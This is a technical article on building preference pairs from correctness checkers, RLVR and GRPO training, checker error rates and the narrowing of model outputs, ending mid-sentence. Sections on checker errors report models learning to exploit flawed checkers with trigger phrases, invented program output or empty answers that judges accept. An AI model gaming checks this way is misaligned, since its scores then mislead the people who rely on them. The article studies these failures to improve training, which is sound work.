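# Building preference pairs from correctness checks, and whether optimising for correctness narrows what a model does

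## Preference pairs, correctness checks and the range of a model's answers

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one chosen and one rejected. Developers train a language model on many such pairs to make responses like the chosen ones more likely and responses like the rejected ones less likely. In early work, people decided which response was better. When a question has a checkable answer, a program can decide instead, for example by comparing the last line of a mathematics solution with a known result or by running code against a set of tests. Such a program is a checker, which many papers call a verifier. Sometimes the checker is a second language model. A response that the checker accepts is a passing output, and any other is a failing output.

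Nobody has to read the responses to build pairs this way. But a correctness check gives two quite different correct solutions the same verdict, so it does nothing to preserve the rarer one. Training could therefore leave a model that is correct more often but produces less varied correct solutions. Papers often call this diversity collapse. A plainer word is narrowing, which means a fall in the variety of a model's outputs compared with the model before training.

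### Answers as probabilities

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response to the prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Software produces an answer by drawing one token after another at random according to these probabilities, so a second run on the same prompt usually gives a different text. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws unlikely tokens.

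In an invented example used throughout, the prompt asks for the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 99, and the checker compares the final number of each answer with 2500. Of eight sampled answers, three pass and five fail. Two of the passing answers use method A, which pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on, giving 25 pairs that each add up to 100. The third uses method B, the rule that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, here $50^2$.

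After pretraining, the long first phase of training on a very large body of text, a model only continues whatever text it receives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to answer by imitating example responses, as the introductory account in *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. The loss is the negative log probability of the example response, summed over its tokens, so each training step makes the example more likely. A developer could run SFT on the three passing outputs above, without using the five failing ones. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, making those three more likely lowers the total probability of the rest, but SFT does not specifically target the wrong ones.

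### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both halves of a pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for human judgements, but the mathematics needs only a chosen and a rejected response. For one pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

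Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy usually taken at the end of SFT. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs.

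The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. The model and the reference are identical at the start, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If a passing output then becomes twice as likely and its failing partner half as likely, with $\beta = 0.1$ the expression inside $\sigma$ is about 0.14 and the loss is about 0.63. With a larger $\beta$, the same shift lowers the loss more, so the loss flattens out while the model is still close to the reference.

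Each update raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update's weight starts at one half, approaches 1 for pairs that the model has in the wrong order relative to the reference, and shrinks towards 0 for pairs it already separates well. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log probability falls faster.

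The formula comes from an older objective: find the model that earns the highest average reward $r(x,y)$, minus $\beta$ times its distance from the reference model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The best possible model for that objective has a closed form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\,/\,Z(x),$$

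where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities. DPO then assumes the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the chance that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Because $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses it cancels, and the DPO loss is what remains. The KL penalty has a bearing on narrowing: Rafailov and colleagues give the upkeep of variety, and protection against collapse onto single high-reward answers, among its purposes. The Bradley–Terry assumption suits a checker less well than it suits people. People disagree, whereas a deterministic checker gives the same verdict every time, and $\sigma$ reaches 1 only in the limit, so the loss sets no point at which the gap is wide enough.

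### Rewards without pairs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) drops the pairs. The model samples fresh outputs during training, the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the update makes rewarded outputs likelier. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced the name. The commonest algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which at first used it with a learned reward model in place of a checker. GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs for one prompt and gives output $i$, with reward $r_i$, the score

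$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In the eight-answer example, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing answer scores about +1.29 and each failing one about −0.77. The update raises or lowers the probability of an answer's tokens in proportion to its score. If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes this as common even with a correct checker.

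*DeepSeekMath* also puts SFT, DPO and GRPO into one scheme. Each method multiplies the gradient of a response's log probability by a coefficient, and the methods differ in where the responses come from, what scores them, and how the score is turned into the coefficient. For SFT the coefficient is always 1. DPO usually trains on pairs sampled before training, while GRPO is on-policy, meaning that it trains on outputs from the current version of the model. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) cites earlier work that established an equivalence between GRPO with two samples per prompt and an online form of DPO. Much of the evidence on narrowing comes from RLVR, and the equivalence is a reason to take that evidence seriously for pairs too, but it does not cover a fixed set of pairs sampled before training.

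### Success in k attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Pass@1 is ordinary single-attempt accuracy. On a whole test set, pass@k is the average over the problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used the measure for Codex, an early model for writing programs, and printed three problems that it solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. With ten attempts the formula gives practically 1, then 0.84, then 0.05. With a hundred, the hardest of the three rises to 0.39. Large $k$ thus brings out solutions that the model produces rarely, which is why work on narrowing leans on it so heavily. (Putting a $p$ estimated from a few samples into the formula gives a biased result, and Chen and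 colleagues supply a corrected estimator.)

Varied samples improve pass@$k$ when $k$ is large but can lower it when $k=1$. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps pass@100 because only one of the hundred samples has to be right.

### From passing outputs to pairs

Early training on checked outputs used only the correct ones. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples of step-by-step reasoning and had it attempt a large set of questions. They fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, then repeated the process with the improved model. Progress stalled because problems the model never solved added nothing to training. For those problems, they gave the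 model the correct answer as a hint, had it reason towards that answer, and trained on the reasoning with the hint removed. The full method scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times as large.

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, objected that keeping only passing solutions throws away most of what a model writes on hard problems. In each of three rounds, they sampled 16 solutions per problem and still trained the answering model only on those that passed. They also paired passing and failing solutions from the same samples and used DPO to train a separate ranker, which picked the best of many candidate solutions at test time. Accuracy was 6 to 17 percentage points higher on mathematics, and 4 to 12 points higher on code, than with earlier methods of self-training and ranking. When they used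 the ranker to write solutions, its accuracy began to fall after a small number of updates. Pairs that teach a model to rank solutions therefore do not automatically make it better at writing them. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, did train the answering model itself on such pairs with large gains, but they needed a modified loss.

RLVR has since become the main way to use a checker. Gupta and Joshi write that most open reasoning models are now built on it. It often follows a DPO stage. Lambert and colleagues ran SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) kept the same three stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues also kept them in *Olmo 3* (2025), and observed gains at each stage of their reasoning model. All three are related projects of the Allen Institute for AI, so they are weak evidence about the wider field. Other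 projects may skip the DPO stage. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* calls SFT followed by RLVR the conventional sequence, and *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a heavy SFT stage followed by 200 steps of RLVR.

A DPO stage also doesn't imply that a checker built the pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of the Olmo 3 pairs, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen response and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected response. Another part of the data used GPT-4.1 as the judge. Training stages can also have very different effects, as in the largest Tülu 3 model. It scored 63.4 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, after SFT, 59.9 after DPO and 67.3 after RLVR, while its score on a test of general chat rose from 30.4 to 49.8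 at the DPO stage. If a model of this family turns out narrower after DPO, correctness pairs are not the obvious cause.

### What the eight answers leave open

Three passing and five failing outputs can form fifteen preference pairs, and Hosseini and colleagues used all such combinations to train their ranker. Method A would be on the chosen side of ten pairs and method B of five, so training would reinforce the already more common method twice as often. GRPO also favours A, since it gives an advantage of +1.29 to each of two A outputs and to only one B output. A developer could instead use one pair per method, or a single pair for the whole problem, and would also have to decide whether to use failing outputs that are nearly correct or ones that are far from correct.

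A higher test score can mean several things when the same checker was used in training, and this setup is easy to find. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), GRPO training scored each boxed final answer "with the same deterministic verifier used for evaluation", under the same format clean-up rules. A higher score after such training can mean that the model solves more problems, but it can also mean that the model has learnt to write its answers in a form the checker accepts, or that it has found wrong answers that pass. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes, and a test with the same checker would count those mistakes as successes.

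Before training, method B appears in about one sample in eight, so the probability that eight fresh samples include it is $1-(7/8)^8$, or 0.66. Suppose that training cuts its share to one in a hundred while method A comes to succeed nearly every time. The probability of seeing B in eight samples drops to 0.08, yet both pass@1 and pass@8 on this problem go up. Any damage would appear on a different prompt. For example, if asked how many odd numbers, counting from 1, add up to 2500, a model that still has method B can just take the square root, while method A is awkward to apply.

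## Choosing a checker and measuring its errors

A checker that compares the last line of an answer with "2500" will fail a correct solution that ends in "2,500" or "50²". This is a false negative. A false positive is a wrong output that passes. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct outputs that fail, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that pass. Papers often report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of passing outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct outputs that pass, or 1 − FNR.

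All of these depend on what the developer means by correct. A solution to the odd-number problem might contain two mistakes that cancel out and still reach the right answer, 2500. A developer who cares only about the final number would call that solution correct, while one who cares about the reasoning would call it a false positive.

### How each kind of checker tends to err

Rule-based answer checkers extract the final answer, tidy its notation and compare it with a reference. They rarely pass a wrong answer but often fail a correct one. Gupta and Joshi's review reports that on mathematics these checkers have precision of at least 0.99 and average recall of 0.86 to 0.93, but on general-science questions their recall is only 0.35 to 0.58. The underlying measurements come from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which tested three popular checkers on solutions from a strong reasoning model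 with 32 billion parameters. All three had precision above 0.99. Recall fell to 0.78 on one hard dataset, and it was lower when stronger models wrote the solutions.

A checker's settings account for much of its error. In an audit summarised by Gupta and Joshi, Xin ran four configurations of common mathematics checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. The audit also found that one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger, a false positive that can't be seen in the overall rates.

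Unit tests tend to err the other way, because a wrong program passes if no test happens to reach its bug. When researchers gave HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, 80 times as many tests, measured pass@k fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9%. On 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch known to be wrong that still passed. Writing more tests does not always fix this. Gupta and Joshi report that tests language models wrote to repair weak test suites were defective 61.9% of the time and failed the reference solution.

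A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it comes closer to certainty than other checkers. But it checks the proof against the formal statement it was given, which may not express the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks with 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. A system that translated ordinary answers into formal statements and then proved them reached a precision of only 84.5%.

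Language models can judge answers that no rule can parse, but they mostly err by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues tested a model judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and measured 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. A rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM is an exception. In a test with artificially corrupted answers, it accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. Model judges also pass some text regardless of the answer, a weakness that rules mostly lack. Responses without any content, such as a lone symbol or a stock opening phrase, passed 80.6% of the time with Llama-3-70B as the judge and 14.6% with GPT-4o. Using a panel of judges helps less than its size suggests, since nine leading models provided about as much information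 as two independent votes.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

An error is random if it strikes every correct output with one fixed probability and every wrong output with another, whatever the output contains. A single number then describes how informative the checker is:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}.$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. A perfect checker has $J=1$, a coin toss has $J=0$, and a checker with negative $J$ passes a larger share of wrong outputs than of correct ones. In the MATH-500 measurements above, $J$ is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the model judge.

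Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what $J$ does in GRPO. A correct output earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong output with probability FPR, so their average rewards differ by exactly $J$. After GRPO's division by the standard deviation $\sigma$, the scores of correct and wrong outputs differ by $J/\sigma$ on average. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, the probability $p$ of a wrong answer then changes at the rate

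$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so wrong answers become rarer if $J$ is above zero and more common if it is below. Noise that leaves $J$ positive only slows this down.

They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. After two passes through the data, it solved 20.8% with no verdicts flipped, 18.6% at $J=0.7$, 13.4% at $J=0$ and 0.16% at $J=-0.1$. False positives lowered accuracy more than false negatives did. At $J=0.3$, the model solved 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives.

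In theory, every positive $J$ leads to the same final accuracy, but two passes are too few to confirm this, and Rad and colleagues leave the question open. Their analysis also changes when a KL penalty is added. Training then settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back towards the reference model, and that point depends on $J$. DPO is derived from an objective with such a penalty, so longer training may not cancel out errors in the pairs.

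### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real checkers seldom err at random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the question or the output. A model can learn to produce or avoid that feature, so the error rates change during training.

They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, so they always knew which answers were right. They then deliberately added errors to the checker. They trained two models, Qwen and OLMo, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four outputs for each of 64 new questions per step. Before training, Qwen got 20.6% of answers right and OLMo got 16.2%, at the sampling temperature used in training. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on 500 fresh questions after training, in per cent.

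| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random errors, FPR 50% | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random errors, FNR 50% | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer with a certain stock opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer with a certain word linked to program code | 0.6 | 2.0 |

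The formatting rule did almost no lasting harm because both models stopped using the mark. In a more extreme run, the checker marked every correct answer in English as wrong, and the Qwen model learnt to answer in Chinese. Accuracy recovers in such cases, but the model loses a valid way of writing. It could lose a solution method in the same way. If solutions by method B usually end in "50²" and the checker cannot read that, correct uses of B become the rejected answers in the preference pairs, and training teaches the model to avoid them.

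False positives did far more damage. With the checker that accepted near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. After that, nearly every output earned the reward, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from and accuracy stopped improving. The two trigger words had very different effects because the models wrote different kinds of answers with each. Answers with the opening word contained ordinary working, which was mostly right, while answers with the coding word contained invented program output instead of arithmetic.

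Egashira and colleagues measured this by averaging the scores that outputs with a given trigger would earn from an error-free checker. They then trained about sixty more models, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Common phrases led to collapse if they tended to accompany wrong answers and to a plateau if they tended to accompany right ones. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers mostly disappeared before they could do harm.

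The error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to how training will end. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value started with fewer false positives than the two-sided version but led to worse results. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the coding word, so the flawed checker trained it about as well as a clean one. Using the true checker once every ten steps largely turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required using it every second step.

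These errors were planted in an easy task, but Gupta and Joshi report similar outcomes with natural errors. In one set of experiments that used a model to judge competition mathematics, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs that the judge accepted.

### How much noise is tolerable

Several studies conclude that RLVR still works well with noisy rewards. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. Shao and colleagues trained on reference answers that were supposedly all wrong and came within 5% of the result from training on correct answers.

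Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined Shao and colleagues' data. The "wrong" reference answers were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong. In an initial check of 20, 8 were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had missed an equivalent form. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each problem, and a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge to find references that matched one. Removing these cut the data by 16.4% and left 12,769 problems with wrong references. A final hand check of 100 examples found no mistakes by the judge, which puts its error rate below 3% with 95% confidence.

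Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the cleaned-up wrong answers than when trained on right answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two other families of competition problems. Training on the wrong answers worked no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in the required box. When 10% of the references were wrong, the average score across the benchmarks was already 1.5 points lower. The model's pass@k was also lower than before training for every $k$ above 1, by up to 6.1%. Five modified versions of GRPO, some designed for noisy rewards, did not recover the lost points.

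They repeated the test with natural mistakes, using 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of the 600. Across five models, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two camps by distinguishing between two types of error. Random flips don't consistently reward any particular mistake, but a wrong reference answer rewards the same one on every pass through the data. In the mathematics experiment, the model already tended to make that mistake. Zhu and Kang found that the average training reward was 149% higher on the wrong references than on the right ones.

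This explains most of the conflict, but some results with purely random errors are still hard to reconcile with it. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' set-up at 30% flips, where $J$ is still 0.4. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. The OLMo model in the table above also finished 13.5 points short when half of its correct answers were randomly marked wrong. The amount of noise that is harmless evidently also depends on the model and the training settings, so a figure from one Qwen model does not establish a general tolerance.

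### What the errors do to preference pairs

All the training results so far come from RLVR. The arithmetic of which answers pass and which fail carries over most directly to preference pairs. Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers right, the checker has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%, and its errors don't depend on the content of the answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are correct and 270 of those pass, while 35 of the 700 wrong answers also pass. So 270 of the 305 passing answers are correct, or 88.5%, and 665 of the 695 failing answers are wrong, or 95.7%. If the developer builds each pair by drawing one passing and one failing answer at random, about 85% of pairs will have a correct chosen answer and a wrong rejected one.

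The table repeats the calculation for harder prompts. In each pair type the chosen answer comes first.

| Answers correct | Passing outputs correct | Correct over wrong | Wrong over wrong | Correct over correct | Wrong over correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88.5% | 84.7% | 11.0% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 65.9% | 32.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 73.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

$J$ is 0.85 in every row, so $J$ alone is a poor guide to the quality of pairs. On hard prompts, false positives cause nearly all the damage. In the last row, eliminating false negatives would raise the share of passing outputs that are correct only from 27% to 29%, whereas cutting the FPR to 1% would raise it to 65%. For building pairs, a strict checker that misses some correct answers is therefore usually better than a lenient one, as long as it does not single out one style or method.

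A checker's precision depends on how often the model it checks is right, so a published precision may not hold for a different model. With an FPR of 1% and an FNR of 10%, precision is 99.9% for a model that gets 90% of its answers right and 65% for a model that gets 2% right. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports precision above 99%, measured on the outputs of a strong model.

Pairs that prefer a wrong answer to a correct one do the most direct harm. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) shows that the first DPO update from such a pair is the exact opposite of the update from the same pair correctly ordered. These reversed pairs also gain relative weight as the model improves, because DPO gives more weight to pairs whose labels disagree with the model's ranking. They are rare in the table, where the usual fault is a pair of two wrong answers. If the checker's errors are random, pairs of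 wrong answers don't push the model in a consistent direction. But if the checker keeps passing wrong answers that share some feature of the text, that feature recurs among the chosen answers and DPO makes it more likely.

A fixed set of pairs gives some protection against a model learning to exploit the checker's errors, because the checker does not score new outputs during training. This protection weakens when the developer samples new outputs from the trained model and builds another set of pairs from them.

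There is little direct evidence on pairs, but it supports the same conclusion. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied repeated rounds of DPO on mathematics and had human experts re-examine passing outputs. They grouped prompts by how many samples it took to get a passing output after one or more failures. The experts judged 28% of passing outputs to be false positives when the first pass came on the second sample, 35% when it came on the third or fourth, and 49% when it came on the fifth to eighth. These shares are far above the 1% that a precision of 0.99 implies. A likely reason is the stricter standard, as Rao and colleagues are concerned with lucky guesses that reach the right answer by broken logic.

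Lin built pairs for questions about images by having a model judge score four answers per question, then using the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. On MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, the method raised accuracy on unseen questions by 8.0 points. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, accuracy averaged over six combinations of model and judge rose by 3.52 points on the training questions but fell by 1.42 points on unseen ones. The judge was only part of the problem, since pairs ordered by the true answers raised accuracy on the unseen questions by just 0.80 points. The test set was also small, at 200 questions.

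Keeping a pair only if the judge gave the chosen answer a high score worked better than using the unfiltered pairs in all six combinations. In one combination, stricter versions of this filter raised the share of correct chosen answers from 52% to 87%. Filtering by the gap between the two scores lowered the share to 47%. The gap can be large because the rejected answer is terrible, even if the chosen answer is also wrong.

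### Auditing a checker

A developer can measure most of this before training, with a few days of reading:

1. Sample outputs from the model that is about to be trained, run the checker, and sort the prompts into groups by the share of outputs that pass.
2. In each group, draw at random perhaps 100 passing and 100 failing outputs, and have someone who knows the subject label them without seeing the verdicts.
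3. Compute $a$, the share of passing outputs that are wrong, and $b$, the share of failing outputs that are correct. Random pairing will then give about $(1-a)(1-b)$ pairs of the intended kind.
4. Read the errors for a common cause, such as a notation, a missing test or a wrong reference answer. Repair it, run the checker again on the stored outputs, and label a fresh sample.
5. Drop the prompts in any group where $a$ remains high.

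If $q$ is the share of all outputs in the group that pass, the error rates follow from the same labels:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)(1-b)}, \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{(1-q)\,b}{(1-q)\,b + q(1-a)}.$$

The grouping matters because an average over all prompts hides the error rate on the hard ones, where passing outputs are least reliable. Those groups also contain few passing outputs, so it may be feasible to read every one and keep only the prompts whose passing outputs prove correct. Human labels matter too, because model judges can miss many false positives. On outputs where Rao and colleagues' experts found 28%, 35% and 49% false positives, one model judge found 11.8%, 18.4% and 24.4%, and another found 6.7%, 9.5% and 12.6%.

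Correcting false negatives can add little training time. Gupta and Joshi describe a set-up in which a small model rechecks only the outputs that the rule-based checker rejected. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points in RLVR and took 6% more time per step, but nobody reported the small model's false-positive rate, which is the more important number for preference pairs.

A random sample can easily miss an exploitable error. If a trigger appears in one passing output in a hundred, a random sample of 100 passing outputs will contain no example of it 37% of the time. It is therefore worth testing a model judge with empty, irrelevant and content-free answers to see whether any pass. The developer should also repeat the audit on the trained model's outputs before building another round of pairs, and look for any phrase or format that has become much more common among the passing outputs.

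## Sampling answers and forming the pairs

Once an audit has shown where a checker is reliable, a developer can turn its verdicts into preference pairs. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Sample $N$ answers to each prompt from the model that training will start from, at a temperature high enough for the answers to differ. Store each answer's text, its length, and whether it ended on its own or hit the length limit.
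2. Discard truncated answers, answers in the wrong format and exact duplicates.
3. Run the checker on the rest and split them into a passing pool and a failing pool.
4. Set aside every prompt for which one of the pools is empty.
5. For each remaining prompt, pair passing answers (chosen) with failing ones (rejected), up to a fixed number of pairs.
6. Compare the lengths of chosen and rejected answers over the whole dataset, and change the pairing if one side is consistently longer.

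Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Reflector*, followed essentially the first five. Their model receives screenshots from before and after an action on a phone, writes an explanation, and ends with a yes or no on whether the action worked and helped with the task. The checker compares that verdict with a label the researchers had audited by hand. They sampled five responses for each of 880 recorded actions at temperature 0.8 and kept only complete, correctly formatted ones. After removing duplicates, they took at most two wrong responses per input and paired each with a right one. This produced 559 pairs, so at least 321 inputs produced no pairs.

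Guo and colleagues warn that a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation. A response can get a yes-or-no question right by luck, and DPO then makes the whole text more likely, including any faulty explanation.

The filter for truncated answers matters because an answer cut off before its final line always fails an answer match. If such answers stay in the failing pool, many rejected responses will be very long without containing any mistake, and DPO will mainly teach the model to write less. But once they are removed, nothing in the data discourages the model from working endlessly. Duplicates are common when answers are short, as with database queries. Two long solutions that use the same method rarely match word for word, so removing duplicates does little to even out the methods.

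### Which prompts yield a pair

Suppose each answer to a prompt passes with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $N$ answers pass with probability $p^N$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. In every other case there is at least one answer of each kind, so the chance that the prompt yields a pair is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

The formula treats $p$ and $1-p$ alike, so most rows of this table cover both a hard and an easy prompt.

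| Chance that one answer passes | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 5% or 95% | 9.5% | 18.5% | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| 10% or 90% | 18.0% | 34.4% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 25% or 75% | 37.5% | 68.0% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 87.5% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

With eight samples, a problem that the model solves half the time is about 13 times as likely to yield a pair as one that it solves 1% or 99% of the time. The pairs therefore come mostly from problems of middling difficulty for this model. The number of pairs is hard to predict from average accuracy. If half of the problems have a pass rate of 1% and the other half 99%, the average is 50%, yet only 7.7% of the problems yield a pair. Sampling answers to a few hundred problems first and counting how many yield a pair is safer.

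In the formula, $p$ is the probability that an answer passes the check, including false positives. A prompt that the model never solves should yield no pair, but with a false-positive rate of 5% it yields one 34% of the time at $N=8$ and 56% at $N=16$, and both answers in every such pair are wrong.

### All combinations or a fixed number

If $k$ of the $N$ answers pass, a developer can form $k(N-k)$ pairs, as Hosseini and colleagues did for their ranker. At a pass rate of $p$, the expected number per prompt is $N(N-1)\,p(1-p)$. For $N=8$ that is 14 pairs at a pass rate of 50% and 0.55 at 1%, a ratio of about 25. The ratio is 13 with one pair per prompt, so using all combinations gives even more weight to problems with pass rates near 50%. It also repeats answers. The fifteen pairs from the eight-answer example contain only eight different answers, and each passing answer occurs five times.

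Capping the number of pairs per prompt spreads training over more prompts but uses fewer of the correct solutions to each. With one pair per prompt, only one passing answer is used and rarer methods usually drop out, so the rule for choosing that answer matters a good deal. DPO-R1, a widely used recipe, takes the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a random failing one as rejected, so it needs a tie-break when the checker only passes or fails answers. Over many prompts, breaking ties at random selects methods in proportion to how often they appear among the passing answers, while always taking the shortest passing answer would favour methods with short solutions.

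### When no answer passes

The simplest option is to drop the prompt, as Guo and colleagues did, but then the model never trains on the problems that are hardest for it. The alternative is to get a correct answer from another source.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Iterative Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, sampled ten responses per question at temperature 0.7 from both the fine-tuned model in training and the model from before fine-tuning. They paired passing responses with failing ones when the fine-tuned model had produced both. When it failed but the older model had succeeded, they used the older model's response as the chosen one. For problems the model had not learnt at all, they used the reference solution from the training data.

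Borrowed answers can differ from the rejected ones in much more than correctness. In the data of Li and colleagues, chosen and rejected responses were on average 87% and 78% similar, character by character, in two sets of database queries, but only 50% in code and 38% in mathematics. If every borrowed solution has its own style, DPO can separate the pair by style and learn little about the mistake. But when the two responses are very similar, the standard DPO loss can make both less likely.

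PACE, a method from Rao and colleagues, samples two answers per prompt. If both are correct, it discards the prompt, and if only one is correct, the two form an ordinary pair. If both are wrong, it shows the model one of its wrong solutions and the true answer, and has the model find the error and write a corrected solution. A filter then removes the final answer from the corrected solution, gives the remaining reasoning back to the model, and keeps the correction only if the model reaches the right answer again. The corrected solution becomes the chosen response and the original attempt the rejected one.

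The results depend heavily on how the corrections are made. With Llama-3.1-8B, the full method averaged 22.2% on five sets of mathematics problems, and leaving out the filter lowered this to 21.0%. Giving the model only the true answer, without its own failed attempt, lowered the average to 18.0%. Dropping the prompts with two wrong answers gave 21.7%, so training on a badly made chosen answer can be worse than leaving the prompt out. SFT on the corrected solutions alone gave 11.0%, compared with 17.9% before training.

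### How many answers to sample

A larger $N$ yields more pairs, and common recipes use 8 or 16 samples. Rao and colleagues argue for two or three, for two reasons. One is that a first pass after many failures is more often a false positive, as their experts found. The other applies even with a perfect checker. If a correct answer has probability $1/N$ under the reference model and training raises it to $\eta$, the KL divergence from the reference on that prompt must be at least

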